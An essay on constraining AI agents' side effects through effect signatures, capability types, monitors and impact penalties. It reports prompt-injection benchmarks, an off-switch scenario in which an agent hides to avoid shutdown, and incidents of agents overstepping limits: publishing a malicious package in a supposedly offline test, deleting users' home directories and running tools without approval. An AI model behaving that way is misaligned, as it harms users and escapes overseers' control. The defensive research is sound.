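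That is much the same information that AUP needed as the auxiliary reward "B present". On a drive with no archive, a signature by kind must permit deleting both files or neither, so it does no better than a penalty without this information.

### Capabilities and handlers

An effect's footprint is harder to check than its kind because agents often choose a file while the program is running. If a program deletes "the oldest file on the drive", a compiler can determine that it deletes a file but not which one.

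One remedy is to require a program to hold a *capability*, an unforgeable value that lets it perform a given operation, instead of letting it reach files by name. If the agent's program receives a capability for A and none for B, it cannot delete B, whatever file names it computes. Capabilities date from the 1960s, and most systems that use them enforce them only while a program runs. A compiler can do more of the enforcement if the type of each piece of code also lists the capabilities it holds.

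The programming language Effekt treats effects and capabilities as two views of the same thing. Effekt's *Effect Safety* gives the example of a division function that may raise an error called exc. Its signature lists exc as a requirement, so any code that calls the function has to supply a capability for raising that error. A function with an empty list of requirements can't call it.

The caller can meet the requirement with a *handler*, code that intercepts a requested operation and determines what it does. In Effekt's example, the handler makes the calculation return 0 when somebody divides by zero. Handlers can do more than deal with errors. For the shared drive, a designer could write one that intercepts every request to delete a file, archives the file instead and lets the program continue, without any change to the program's code.

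A handler changes the effects that reach the outside. If the program has effects ε, the handler intercepts the operations in H and the handler's own effects are εₕ, the result has effects

(ε ∖ H) ∪ εₕ

A handler removes the operations it intercepts from the list and adds its own, so the archiving handler changes {delete A} to {archive A}. This is usually what people want in ordinary software, because a function's caller doesn't need to know about errors the function handles itself. But with an agent, it can hide a request that somebody should know about.

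### ETAS and the hidden write

ETAS, a language for AI agents by Tan and colleagues, keeps two records for each piece of code. The first is the usual list of *escaping effects*, the operations that no handler has intercepted and that can therefore reach the outside world. The second is a *request summary*, which lists in order every operation the code may request, including those that a handler intercepts.

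The main example is a code review. An agent called the reviewer reads a software project and proposes a patch, which is a set of edits. A parent program asks a person to approve the patch and applies it if the person agrees. The developer wants to guarantee that the reviewer never requests a write, that every write request comes after a request for approval, and that a preview mode leaves the files unchanged without hiding that the program asked to change them.

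The preview mode uses a handler called DryRun, which intercepts each write, discards it and lets the program continue. If a later edit adds a write inside the reviewer and wraps it in DryRun, the reviewer's escaping effects still include only reading, so an ordinary effect system would accept the change. ETAS rejects it because the write stays in the request summary and the reviewer's specification doesn't allow writes.

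A write should be rejected even if a handler keeps it from having any effect, because the handler may not always be there, and people make mistakes about which environment a program is running in. Tan and colleagues cite an evaluation that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had been told it was in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the public internet reachable, and the model published a malicious software package that affected outside users.

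### Approval before write

A *trace specification* is a rule about which operations a program may request and in what order. Let g be a request for approval and w a request to write. ETAS translates "approval before write" into the pattern

P = 1 ⊔ g; (g ⊔ w)\*

Here 1 stands for no requests, ⊔ for "or", the semicolon for "then" and the star for "any number of times". The program may make no requests. If it makes any, the first must be for approval, and after that it may request approvals and writes in any order.

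The function that applies a patch has the request summary

A = g; (1 ⊔ w)

because it asks for approval and then either stops or writes. The compiler checks that P permits every sequence in A, including unfinished ones. There are three: nothing, g, and g followed by w. P permits them all, so the compiler accepts the function. If a programmer swaps the two requests, one possible sequence starts with w, which P forbids, and the compiler rejects the program. The swap changes neither the types nor the escaping effects, so without the trace specification the mistake would get through.

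The compiler can't always tell whether a program will request approval before it writes, because the order may depend on something that happens during the run. In those cases, ETAS keeps a *residual monitor*, a small piece of code that tracks the requests as they come and stops the program if a write arrives too early.

The rule also covers work that an agent delegates. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report in which a user of the coding agent Goose had required approval for sensitive tools, but a helper agent started in automatic mode and ran one without asking. ETAS counts a helper's requests towards its caller's summary, and the caller's monitor observes them.

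However, "approval before write" only requires the program to request approval, not to receive it. The program has to check the answer separately. A single request is enough for any number of later writes. The monitor also tracks only the names of operations, not what they apply to, so a similar rule for deletion on the shared drive would let an agent ask about file A and then delete file B.

ETAS leaves those details to the *host*, the trusted software that performs operations in the outside world. Before acting, the host checks the actual file or patch against the relevant permissions and consent. Somebody has to write these checks, which cover much of what an ordinary user would mean by approval.

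### What the ETAS proofs and tests cover

Tan and colleagues prove that ETAS is sound in a broader sense than Lucassen's. At every point in every run, the requests so far satisfy the trace specification. The program also performs an outside operation only if its signature declares it and the host permits it. This is true whatever tool calls the language model proposes, because those calls must pass the same checks.

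The proof makes two main assumptions. All contact with the outside world must go through the declared operations (security researchers call this *complete mediation*), and the basic operations must have no unreported effects. For example, if an archive tool deletes its oldest file when it runs out of room and doesn't report the deletion, an agent using it can lose data without violating the theorem.

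To test the compiler, Tan and colleagues wrote six short programs. It accepted the two correct ones, which both requested approval before writing, one with a dry run and one without. It rejected the other four: one never requested approval, one requested it too late, one put a forbidden write behind a handler, and one wrote without declaring it. They also built a separate model of the trace rules in Python and tested 384 specifications against all 1,093 possible sequences of up to six requests, each for approval, reading or writing. All 419,712 results agreed with a direct check of the rules.

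A further test used Nomo, a coding agent that they wrote in ETAS. They ran the part that decides which files to read, with handlers supplying scripted model replies and tool results. It finished normally in four of ten scenarios and refused where it should have in the other six. The recorded requests matched expectations in all ten.

These results are good evidence that the compiler follows its rules. The scenarios used scripted replies, so they don't show how often a real model would request something forbidden or how often the rules would block useful work.

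### TACIT and classified data

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with real models. In its system, TACIT, an agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT type-checks each program and runs it only if it passes. Agents connect to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools, so existing agents can use it without modification.

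Types in TACIT list the capabilities that a value holds. For example, a function that writes some text to file f has the type

String →{f} Unit

which means that it takes text, may use f and returns nothing informative. A function whose list is empty is *pure*. It can calculate, but it can't write to a file, print or send anything over a network.

TACIT protects sensitive text by putting it in a wrapper called Classified. A program can work on the contents only by supplying a pure function, and TACIT wraps the result too. For example, a function can count the words in a secret contract, but if it also tries to save the contract to file f, its type includes f and the compiler rejects it. When the program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees only asterisks, while the user sees the text through a separate channel.

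Some work on secrets, such as summarising the changes between two contracts, needs a language model. The program can send the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, and the summary comes back wrapped too. The agent can therefore organise the job without reading either contract.

These guarantees depend on the agent being unable to forge a capability or make the compiler lose track of one. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that bans the Scala features that would let it do either. Machine-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a separate argument.

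TACIT restricts which ordinary files a program can access. A program requests access to a directory and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects code that carries the capability out of that block, and the library refuses paths outside the directory at runtime. Inside the directory, the program can read, write and delete. If files A and B share a directory, a program that deletes both will pass every check. To allow only archiving, a designer would have to change the library.

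### The TACIT experiments

The safety benchmark gave agents a software project with a directory of secrets, including passwords and classified documents. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted texts designed to make the agent reveal secrets, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran all 131 trials on two models, with and without the Classified wrapper, and counted a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

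| Model | No leak, with types | No leak, without types | Ordinary tasks done, with types | Ordinary tasks done, without types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. The planted texts accounted for only three of these leaks, all by MiniMax. The types made the most difference when the user asked for secrets, since MiniMax revealed them in 8 of those 11 trials. Odersky and colleagues caution that Claude's lower task score without types may be an artefact of the setup, because it often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing.

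The benchmark measured only leaks and correct answers, so an agent that summarised a report correctly and then deleted the rest of the project's files could have received full marks on both.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that uses planted text to test whether attackers can divert agents handling banking, office work, messaging and travel. In 1,926 trials across two models, the benchmark counted one attack as successful. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the hotel the attacker wanted to promote. Odersky and colleagues consider this a scoring error, because the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

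Having to write typed programs did little harm to the agents' ordinary work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models had task completion rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with standard tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5's score dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the τ²-bench tests, at most 7.93% of programs had to be retried because of compiler errors, and those usually compiled after one or two retries.

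The scores in the customer service tests show that models can write code in this form without much trouble. But the typed interface offered the same operations as the original tools, so the tests did not measure what happens when a signature removes operations that an agent sometimes needs.

Odersky and colleagues list three things that TACIT doesn't cover:

- *Correctness.* The agent can still do the wrong thing with permitted operations. In the airline test, the function that cancels a reservation accepts any reservation number, so cancelling the wrong customer's flight passes the type check.
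- *Timing.* A program might reveal something about a secret through how long it takes to run.
- *External commands.* The compiler can't check what happens inside another program that the agent starts. Protection then depends on the list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what those programs can reach.

### What a strict policy costs

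*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a strict policy. Its system, ELBA, uses Haskell, whose types already separate pure calculation from effects. When a developer asks an agent for a program of type "integer", the program can't use any files, because doing so would change its type. A developer can also define a narrower set of effects. In one example, an agent that compiles bibliographies can search a database of publications and add entries from it to a file, but it can't add entries it made up.

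ELBA applies the same checks to the surrounding program as to the agent's code. An agent can call other agents, which run under the same policy or a stricter one. For files, ELBA uses directory capabilities much like TACIT's and also relies on a runtime check to catch paths that lead outside those directories.

Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that lowers an agent's privileges to match the source of any untrusted data it reads. For this they used AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Current models resisted all the planted instructions without help, so the experimenters simulated a worst case by forcing agents to carry them out. Each of four models then went through 735 trials:

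| Model | Attacks stopped, no policy | Attacks stopped, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policy stopped every attack but also blocked legitimate actions, so the agent completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. As in the TACIT benchmark, the security score measured whether the attacker succeeded, not how much else the agent changed.

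Zhou and colleagues still see a use for a policy that refuses too much, since it never lets through an action that it forbids. They suggest it could serve as a first filter in systems where people approve an agent's actions. Actions that pass could go ahead automatically, and a person would decide only on the rest.

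## Can a signature pass the tests built for impact penalties?

The experiments on TACIT and ELBA counted leaks and successful attacks, so they show little about how well a signature prevents side effects. The gridworlds that researchers built for impact penalties do test for side effects. No one seems to have published work that tested a signature on them, but they are simple enough that we can work out the results from their rules.

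### What counts as an operation?

On the five boards that Turner and colleagues used, the agent can only move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. It pushes the crate, removes the human, disables the switch or blocks the pallet by moving into them. A signature that lists all four moves therefore permits every accident on the board.

To give the signature a fair chance, suppose a host program sits between the agent and the board. It checks the square ahead and labels each move by its immediate effect, such as "step onto an empty square", "push a box" or "disable the switch". If the signature doesn't list that effect, the host blocks the move and the agent stays where it is.

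| Test | Signature that lists the four moves | Signature over operations named by their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Usually passes, like an agent with no penalty | Passes |
| Pallet heading for a human | Passes | Passes |
| Vase to rescue from a belt | Passes | Passes |
| Vase in the agent's path | Fails | Passes if the agent may enter only empty squares |
| Human pacing up and down | Fails | Passes on the same condition |
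| Off-switch | Fails | Passes if "disable the switch" is an operation and the list omits it |
| Box next to a corner | Fails | Fails if the list includes "push a box"; otherwise the agent can't reach the goal |

### Belts and pallets

The sushi and pallet boards test for interference, and the vase rescue tests for offsetting. Both faults come from comparing the agent's state with a badly chosen baseline. A signature uses no baseline, so the agent has no penalty to reduce and no reason to take the sushi off the belt or put a rescued vase back on it.

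This is a weak success, because an agent with no penalty already does well on all three boards. Krakovna and colleagues found that the unreachability penalty with a starting-state baseline also passes the sushi test. It passes because the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it doesn't influence the agent's choice.

Naming operations by their effect helps a little. In the sushi test, the routes with and without interference take the same number of steps, which is presumably why an agent with no penalty sometimes takes the dish. If the signature doesn't list "take a dish", the agent can't take it. In the rescue test, the signature has to permit taking the vase off the belt but not putting it back.

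### Vases, people and switches

A robot asked only to move across a room may break a vase on the way. If "move" is the declared operation, the robot has still stayed within its signature, because breaking the vase is a consequence of moving and not a separate request.

In a gridworld, the host can prevent this by allowing moves only onto empty squares. The rule protects vases, people and anything else that occupies a square, so its author doesn't need to think of each object in advance. It works because "empty" has a strict definition on the board and the host can always check the next square. The rule is harder to apply to a real robot, because its arm sweeps through continuous space and its cameras may miss a glass vase.

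The off-switch test suits a signature much better. The agent can't finish its task before the shutdown unless it disables the switch, so the best result is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. A signature only has to leave out "disable the switch", whereas AUP passed only with planning, a suitable baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

But an agent can avoid being switched off without touching the switch. Turner and colleagues mention a factory robot that hides. Hiding requires only "move", so the signature would permit it. In principle, AUP would still penalize hiding as a gain in ability.

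### The box in the corner

The box test is the hardest for a signature because the agent has to push the box to reach the goal, and the same push that is harmless on one square has a permanent effect on another.

A designer could list "push right" in the signature and leave out "push down", and the agent would pass the test. But this amounts to solving the puzzle for the agent, and the list would be wrong on a board where the corner was on the right.

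A better solution is to let the type of the effect depend on the state. To push a box sideways, the agent needs a free square on one side to stand on and another on the opposite side for the box to enter. A wall on the left or right therefore rules out sideways movement for good, and a wall above or below rules out vertical movement. For a push that would put the box on square q, the rule is:

- *destructive*, if q has a wall to its left or right and also a wall above or below it;
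- *write*, otherwise.

The host can check this by looking at four squares. If the signature permits writes but refuses destructive operations, the agent has to push the box to the right, and it passes the test.

The rule also depends on which states someone would want to restore. Neither push can be fully undone, so a designer who counted any unrecoverable state as destructive would have to refuse both pushes. The unreachability penalty fails on this board because it is just as strict.

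Checking four squares isn't enough on larger boards, because two boxes side by side against a wall block each other permanently even though neither is in a corner. The designer could add a condition for each such arrangement as it turned up, but to be right every time, the host would have to work out which positions the box could still reach and refuse the push if too many were lost. This check is relative reachability with a cut-off. Running it only for pushes is much less work than measuring the impact of everything the agent does, but the designer would still be using an impact measure.

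Software has the same problem in a milder form. In EffectWorld, the collection of simulated tools that Kovalenko and Redchych built, the footprint of a call depends on its arguments. A call that updates a calendar event has only that event in its footprint, and an argument that is still unknown becomes a wildcard covering every event. But the label "write" or "destructive" is fixed for each tool, whatever the arguments. Changing a delivery address, for instance, always counts as a write, which in a real shop would be right until the parcel left the warehouse and perhaps wrong afterwards.

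Kovalenko and Redchych do handle one kind of dependence on the past. Each tool has a label for whether calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once, which is true of cancelling an order but not of sending an email. Their checker flags repeated calls to tools like the email one, as well as any write to something the agent hasn't first read. The read-before-write rule makes the agent look at the delivery before changing the address, but it doesn't make the agent draw the right conclusion.

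Some programming languages go further with *typestate*, in which the operations allowed on an object depend on its current state, so a program can't read from a file it has already closed. A shop could offer "change address" for parcels in the warehouse and a separate "redirect parcel" for those on the road. On the shared drive, "delete a file that has a backup" could be declared a write and "delete the only copy" a destructive operation. The host would need a reliable record of backups, which is easier to maintain than a model of everything the agent might later want to do.

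### Permission and price

We can compare the two approaches by treating a signature as an extreme penalty that is zero for every listed operation and infinite for every other. An ordinary impact penalty assigns values in between.

In the box test, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The penalty leaves both pushes possible and only has to make the corner route a few points worse than the safe one for the agent to take the detour. A signature can't express such a preference. If it lists both archiving and deletion, an agent on the shared drive has no reason to choose archiving, whereas under relative reachability any λ above zero gives it one.

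An impact penalty also grows with the damage, whereas a signature doesn't limit how often the agent uses a listed operation. The designer could cap the number of calls with a trace specification, but that number is a poor measure of damage because a single call can delete a directory of any size.

Refusal has the advantage of working every time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ as the system runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is useful when occasional harm is tolerable, but less useful for protecting the only copy of the keys. A signature without deletion protects them from the start, provided the declarations are true and the agent has no other way to delete files.

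A signature applies only to the current call, so it can miss damage that happens later. If placing objects on a belt is permitted, the host lets the agent place a vase there, and the vase breaks several steps later without any further request from the agent. A penalty with a stepwise baseline also misses this, unless it simulates the future or, as a comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* suggests, uses a causal model to connect the damage to the action that caused it. But a signature needs no model of the world, which is probably its greatest practical advantage.

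### When substitution works

A signature can replace an impact penalty when the harm corresponds to an operation at an interface that everything the agent does must pass through. "Disable the switch" is an operation on the improved gridworld, so a signature can block it. If the agent could also reach the switch by a route that the host didn't monitor, blocking that operation would not protect the switch. The proof by Tan and colleagues assumes that all of the agent's actions pass through the interface.

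Software meets the condition fairly often because programmers built the things that can change and named the operations that change them. A file disappears from a drive only when something requests its deletion, and the operating system can refuse the request. Payments, emails and permission changes work similarly. When an operation doesn't fit the condition well, a programmer can often improve the fit by splitting the operation into two, as with the parcels.

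A signature can fail to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Overwriting a file with an empty one destroys its contents as surely as deleting it, but many tools would classify that as a write. If an agent can run any command, its interface has a single operation, "run a command", which covers nearly every harm. The designer has to restrict the commands before a signature means much.

In robotics the interface usually consists of motor commands, such as turning a joint by five degrees. Whether this breaks a vase depends on where the vase is, and the vase has no interface that could reject the command. Physical effects also spread by routes that no software controls, such as a spill running under a door. Some robots come close to meeting the condition. A machine in a fenced cell can't reach anything outside it, and a limit on force may prevent many injuries without any list of the people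 or objects nearby. Each of these measures turns one danger (reaching past the fence, pressing too hard) into something a controller can block. Most of what can go wrong in a kitchen can't be reduced to a single quantity such as reach or force.

### Turner's whitelist

In June 2018, Alexander Turner, who later developed AUP, proposed *whitelisting* in *Worrying about the Vase*, writing online as TurnTrout. The method falls between a signature and a penalty. It allows a few effects and penalizes all others. The whitelist contains changes to objects in the world, rather than operations the agent may request.

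The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. It might consider an object 50% likely to be a chair, 30% a phone and 20% a computer. The whitelist contains the permitted changes from one class to another, and the agent learns it from examples of acceptable behaviour. When the agent acts, it checks how its beliefs have changed and receives a penalty proportional to the probability that has moved between classes through changes that aren't on the whitelist.

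Suppose the agent is 90% sure an object is a vase and 5% sure it is a heap of shards. After the agent walks past, the figures are 5% and 90%, so 85 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards". If "vase to shards" isn't on the list, the agent is penalized for the change, even if nobody has mentioned vases to it. Each entry on the list has a direction, so a designer can allow the agent to mend a vase but not to break one.

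TurnTrout also sketched a version without fixed classes. The agent represents each object as a point z in a space where similar objects lie close together, and compares each change with the permitted examples:

dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

z₁ and z₂ are the object before and after, d is ordinary distance, and the minimum is taken over the permitted changes from z_start to z_end. A change close to a permitted one gets a small penalty. This would let the list generalise, though not always as people would like. One commenter pointed out that an agent should be able to learn from a few examples that it may paint any tile any colour, but shouldn't conclude that if a traffic light may turn from red to green, the light may also turn from green to red whenever that is convenient.

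The experiment used the simpler version with classes. It compared a whitelisting agent with an ordinary one on 100 randomly generated boards of up to 5×5 squares, with reward only for reaching the goal quickly. The agents recognized objects imperfectly, with an average confidence of 80% in the right class and varying amounts of noise. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelisting agent finished every board and broke nothing. At the highest level, it failed to finish about ten boards.

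Whitelisting passes the vase test where a signature over moves fails, because it is applied to the result of an action instead of the request. It works on these boards because breaking an object changes its class. Pushing a box into a corner would bring no penalty, since the box is still a box, and TurnTrout was unsure how whitelisting could penalize moving objects, or whether it should. It also doesn't penalize passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, since the drive still looks like a drive. On the shared drive, an agent could likewise scramble the contents of the key file without penalty, because the result would still be recognisable as a file.

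A commenter compared the proposal with work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), whose agent has a list of the features of its surroundings that it may change and asks a person before changing a few others. This is closer to a signature, because the agent treats the list as a constraint and won't make an unlisted change to gain reward. TurnTrout objected that somebody has to list the features and decide where each begins and ends. For example, a door may be open, closed, unlocked or slightly ajar. TurnTrout also objected that the agent would do anything to avoid an effect it didn't know about.

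### Clinginess

Turner was most troubled that a whitelisting agent is penalized for unlisted changes no matter who causes them. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from breaking vases, and might put everything breakable into protective storage before starting its task. Turner called such an agent *clingy* and described the problem as "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures".

Abram Demski, another researcher in the comment thread, thought this was the most damning flaw. In his view, a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI misbehave, but this one would give it a new goal of reducing the impact of everything in the universe. Demski also worried that an agent might cure a patient's disease and then kill the patient, because a survivor would cause many unlisted changes.

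Another commenter suggested adding an inaction baseline. TurnTrout replied that this would only partly help, since people also change their behavior in response to the agent. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* appeared two weeks after the original post and concluded that any measure based on effects in the world faces a trade-off. If the agent is responsible for what other people do, it has a reason to control them, and if it isn't, it has a reason to get them to do the damage for it. By September 2018 Turner had turned to measuring changes in the agent's own abilities, an approach that became AUP.

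A signature does well by Demski's standard. It restricts what the agent may request and adds nothing to its goals, so the agent has no reason to prevent changes in the rest of the world. A badly written signature can make a well-behaved agent useless, but it doesn't give the agent an incentive to interfere.

### Checking a plan against its declared effects

A commenter in the same thread, apparently Jessica Taylor, first author of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), made a suggestion that comes closer to combining the strengths of the two approaches. Somebody had asked how avoiding side effects could help with a task such as "make money", which can't be done without them. Taylor answered that the system could list a plan's effects, such as a product being sold and other people having less money, and score whether they seem acceptable. It would then check for further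 consequences that the listed effects don't explain.

The check compares two predictions, one in which the agent carries out the plan and one in which the declared effects happen on their own. Any difference between them is unexplained. Suppose a robot declares only that it will be on the other side of the room, and a vase is broken in the first prediction but whole in the second. The robot's new position doesn't explain the broken vase, so the check catches the problem, even though the robot only ever requests "move".

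It would not catch the box getting stuck in the corner. If the plan declares that the box will be one square lower, the box is in the corner in both predictions, and the declared move fully explains why it is stuck there. Likewise, if the plan declares that file B will be gone, the loss of the keys follows from that declaration. These harms have to be caught at the scoring stage, where a person or a system must judge whether the declared effects are acceptable.

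The questioner doubted that any scoring method could do this without a full account of human values. An AI might make money by selling useful gadgets, or by hacking a bank, running a Ponzi scheme or selling gadgets that catch fire. Taylor replied that the score could be deliberately cautious instead of complete. People might want the AI neither to cause a certain outcome nor to prevent it, and ordinary score maximisation doesn't capture that preference well.

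Taylor conceded that the proposal leaves most of the difficulty to a separate problem, translating the AI's internal model of the world into terms that people understand. Without that translation, nobody could read the list of effects or tell which consequences it did not explain. The check also needs a model that can predict the broken vase, so it loses the signature's main practical advantage. That requirement may be manageable on a shared drive, because a program can copy the directory, run the plan on the copy and compare the files.

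## What happens to effects that nobody can list in advance?

An obvious objection to effect signatures is that nobody can write a complete list of effects. The list may omit an operation that the agent requests, or a consequence of an operation that it does include. Other people and systems may also react to what the agent did. A signature handles omitted operations well, but unlisted consequences and reactions much less well.

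### Operations outside the list

A host program with a list of permitted operations refuses everything else, including operations nobody thought of, while a list of forbidden operations would let those through. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended listing what is permitted, a principle they called *fail-safe defaults*. For example, if an update gives an agent a tool for sending faxes, the host refuses to send one because faxing isn't on the list, even though nobody had considered it.

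Effect signatures block any effect that has not been declared. When ETAS refuses a request, the program stops with an error and the system records the request, so a developer can see what the agent tried to do. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a similar default. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install the software a project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access, and the system removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts.

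The default protects nothing if the agent can bypass the host. It therefore depends on *complete mediation*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which the ETAS proof assumes. Tan and colleagues cite two cases in which an agent had effects that its instructions seemed to rule out.

In one case, a Codex helper agent was assigned to review code changes without altering anything, but it generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. A user reported this as a bug, and a contributor to the Codex project classified it as model behaviour. The project's files were unchanged, so checking only those files would have revealed nothing wrong. *Generating unnecessary images*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that made unrequested images while writing code, then deleted them. The person who replied called this a known quirk of GPT-5.2. A signature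 that didn't list image generation would have prevented both incidents, provided the image tool's requests went through the same host as the others.

In the other case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a supposedly offline evaluation, and 15 real systems ran it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Telling an agent that the network is closed doesn't close it, so somebody has to block the connection and test that the block works.

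Refusal can also do harm if it comes halfway through a task. Suppose a travel agent's signature lists booking, but its author forgot to include cancelling. The agent books a flight, learns that the trip is off and asks to cancel. The host refuses, and the flight stays booked because a refusal in ETAS ends the program without undoing what it has already done. Refusing by default is therefore safe only where it is safe to stop. Using inaction as a baseline for a moving car has the same problem.

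### Consequences of a listed operation

Researchers in classical AI call the second situation the *ramification problem*, which is the problem of accounting for an action's indirect effects without writing all of them into its description. It is closely related to the frame problem. When a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it, under the law of inertia the spoon would stay behind, because the rule for moving cups doesn't mention spoons.

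Adding spoons to the rule wouldn't help much, because the cup might hold a teabag instead. The usual remedy is to write general laws, such as "whatever is in a container moves with it", and derive the indirect effects from them. But such a law can allow more than one outcome. In a standard example, a suitcase springs open when both of its latches are up. One latch is already up, and somebody lifts the other. The law "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" holds if the suitcase opens, but it also holds if the first latch drops and the suitcase stays shut. One further thing changes in either case, so assuming as little change as possible doesn't determine which will happen. Logicians dealt with this by using causal laws, which specify that raising both latches makes the suitcase open.

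The shared drive can have the same problem. Suppose a payroll program runs every Friday night and reads its cryptographic keys from file B. A signature that permits archiving and restoring any file lets the agent archive B on Friday afternoon. The tool does what its signature declares, and the agent can restore the file on Monday, but by then the company has failed to pay its staff. A designer who knew about the payroll program could write a law stating that the program fails without B, and have the host refuse any operation that would make it fail. But this would cover only the dependencies somebody had thought to write down.

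Limiting an operation's footprint can prevent some unforeseen consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, explained that the model typically tried to create a temporary directory by changing HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal files, and then deleted the home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox. A sandbox that allowed deletion only inside the project would have refused the command, even if nobody had predicted the mistake.

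That works because deleting the home directory is an operation that the host can check. But the missed payroll happens when the payroll program looks for a file and doesn't find it, without making any request to the agent's host.

### What happened and what the software knows

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, offer a way to reason about such failures without listing every possible effect. They study *workflows*, tasks made up of several tool calls, and the *runtime*, the software that makes the calls and keeps track of the results. Their model describes each run as an *effect history*, which records events in the outside world separately from the runtime's observations of them. Its main entries are:

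- attempt(a, ℓ): the runtime makes attempt a at operation ℓ, such as paying an invoice.
- externalize(a, e): the attempt produces effect e in the outside world.
- observe(a, s): the runtime learns that the outcome s is confirmed, failed or unknown.
- commit(w) or abort(w): the runtime completes workflow w or abandons it.
- survives(e): effect e happened, and nothing neutralised it afterwards.

Suppose the runtime pays an invoice and the connection drops before any reply arrives. There are two possible histories:

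| Payment went through | Payment failed |
|---|---|
| attempt(a, pay invoice) | attempt(a, pay invoice) |
| externalize(a, payment) | |
| observe(a, unknown) | observe(a, unknown) |

The payment either happened or didn't. "Unknown" describes only the runtime's information, which is the same in both cases. If the runtime retries the payment, it may pay twice. If it marks the invoice as paid, the supplier may never get the money. If it requests a refund, it may get back money that it never paid.

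Trofimov and Novikov count a blind refund as a fault even if it turns out to be correct, because the runtime guessed. A refund tool that first checks whether the payment happened would avoid the guess. Unknown outcomes also occur in databases, but the systems involved run a recovery procedure that eventually settles them. A tool run by another company usually offers no such procedure, so an outcome can stay unknown indefinitely.

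In this model, a run is safe if the effects that survive are consistent with how the workflow ended. Trofimov and Novikov identify eight patterns, which they call anomalies, that break this rule or risk breaking it:

| Anomaly | What happens | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | A way to recognise a repeated request |
| Missing effect | The workflow completes without an effect it needed | A definite answer about each outcome, and a way to make several effects happen together |
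| Orphaned compensation | The runtime tries to reverse an operation without knowing whether it happened | A definite answer before any reversal |
| Uncompensated residue | The runtime abandons the workflow, but an effect remains | A way to prevent or neutralise leftover effects |
| Premature externalization | An effect that may not last gets out too early, such as a job offer sent before approval | A preview, or a temporary hold |
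| Contaminated speculation | A completed step relies on something that later disappears, such as invitations to a room whose booking has lapsed | A record of which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting externalization | Two independent workflows change the same thing, and the result depends on which goes first | Coordination between them |
| Phantom compensation | The runtime reverses an effect, but somebody's reaction to it remains | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

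Not every workflow has to avoid all eight. An early job offer may be acceptable if the employer can afford to withdraw it.

### A trip and a withdrawn offer

Trofimov and Novikov's main example is an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 in parallel. Each price is within the budget and both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The runtime abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user is left with uncompensated residue, the €900 spent on a trip that isn't going to happen.

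A signature that lists booking and cancelling permits every step, so the tools do nothing undeclared even when the steps combine to cause harm. This harm would be easy to prevent if the tools offered price quotes, because the agent could add up the prices before buying anything. A hold would also work if it expired at no charge. Trofimov and Novikov argue that such a check depends on what the tools offer, because the runtime can't check the budget first if the only way to learn a price is to pay it.

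In their example of a reaction, an agent sends a supplier an offer, and the supplier acts on it. The agent then successfully withdraws the offer. In the notation of effect histories, the offer has been neutralised, but the supplier's action survives. The runtime did not perform that action, has no operation to reverse it, and may have no record of it. The supplier could also be another AI agent with its own workflow.

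The only protection is to control whether and when the supplier sees the offer. That isn't always possible, because an agent negotiating for a user has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

Still, a designer doesn't have to predict the supplier's reaction to know that the agent can't undo it. The designer only needs to know which operations outsiders can see. Kovalenko and Redchych already label sending an email as destructive, whatever the recipient does next. A signature can't list the possible reactions, but it can require a person's approval before the agent runs an operation that invites them.

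### Four limits

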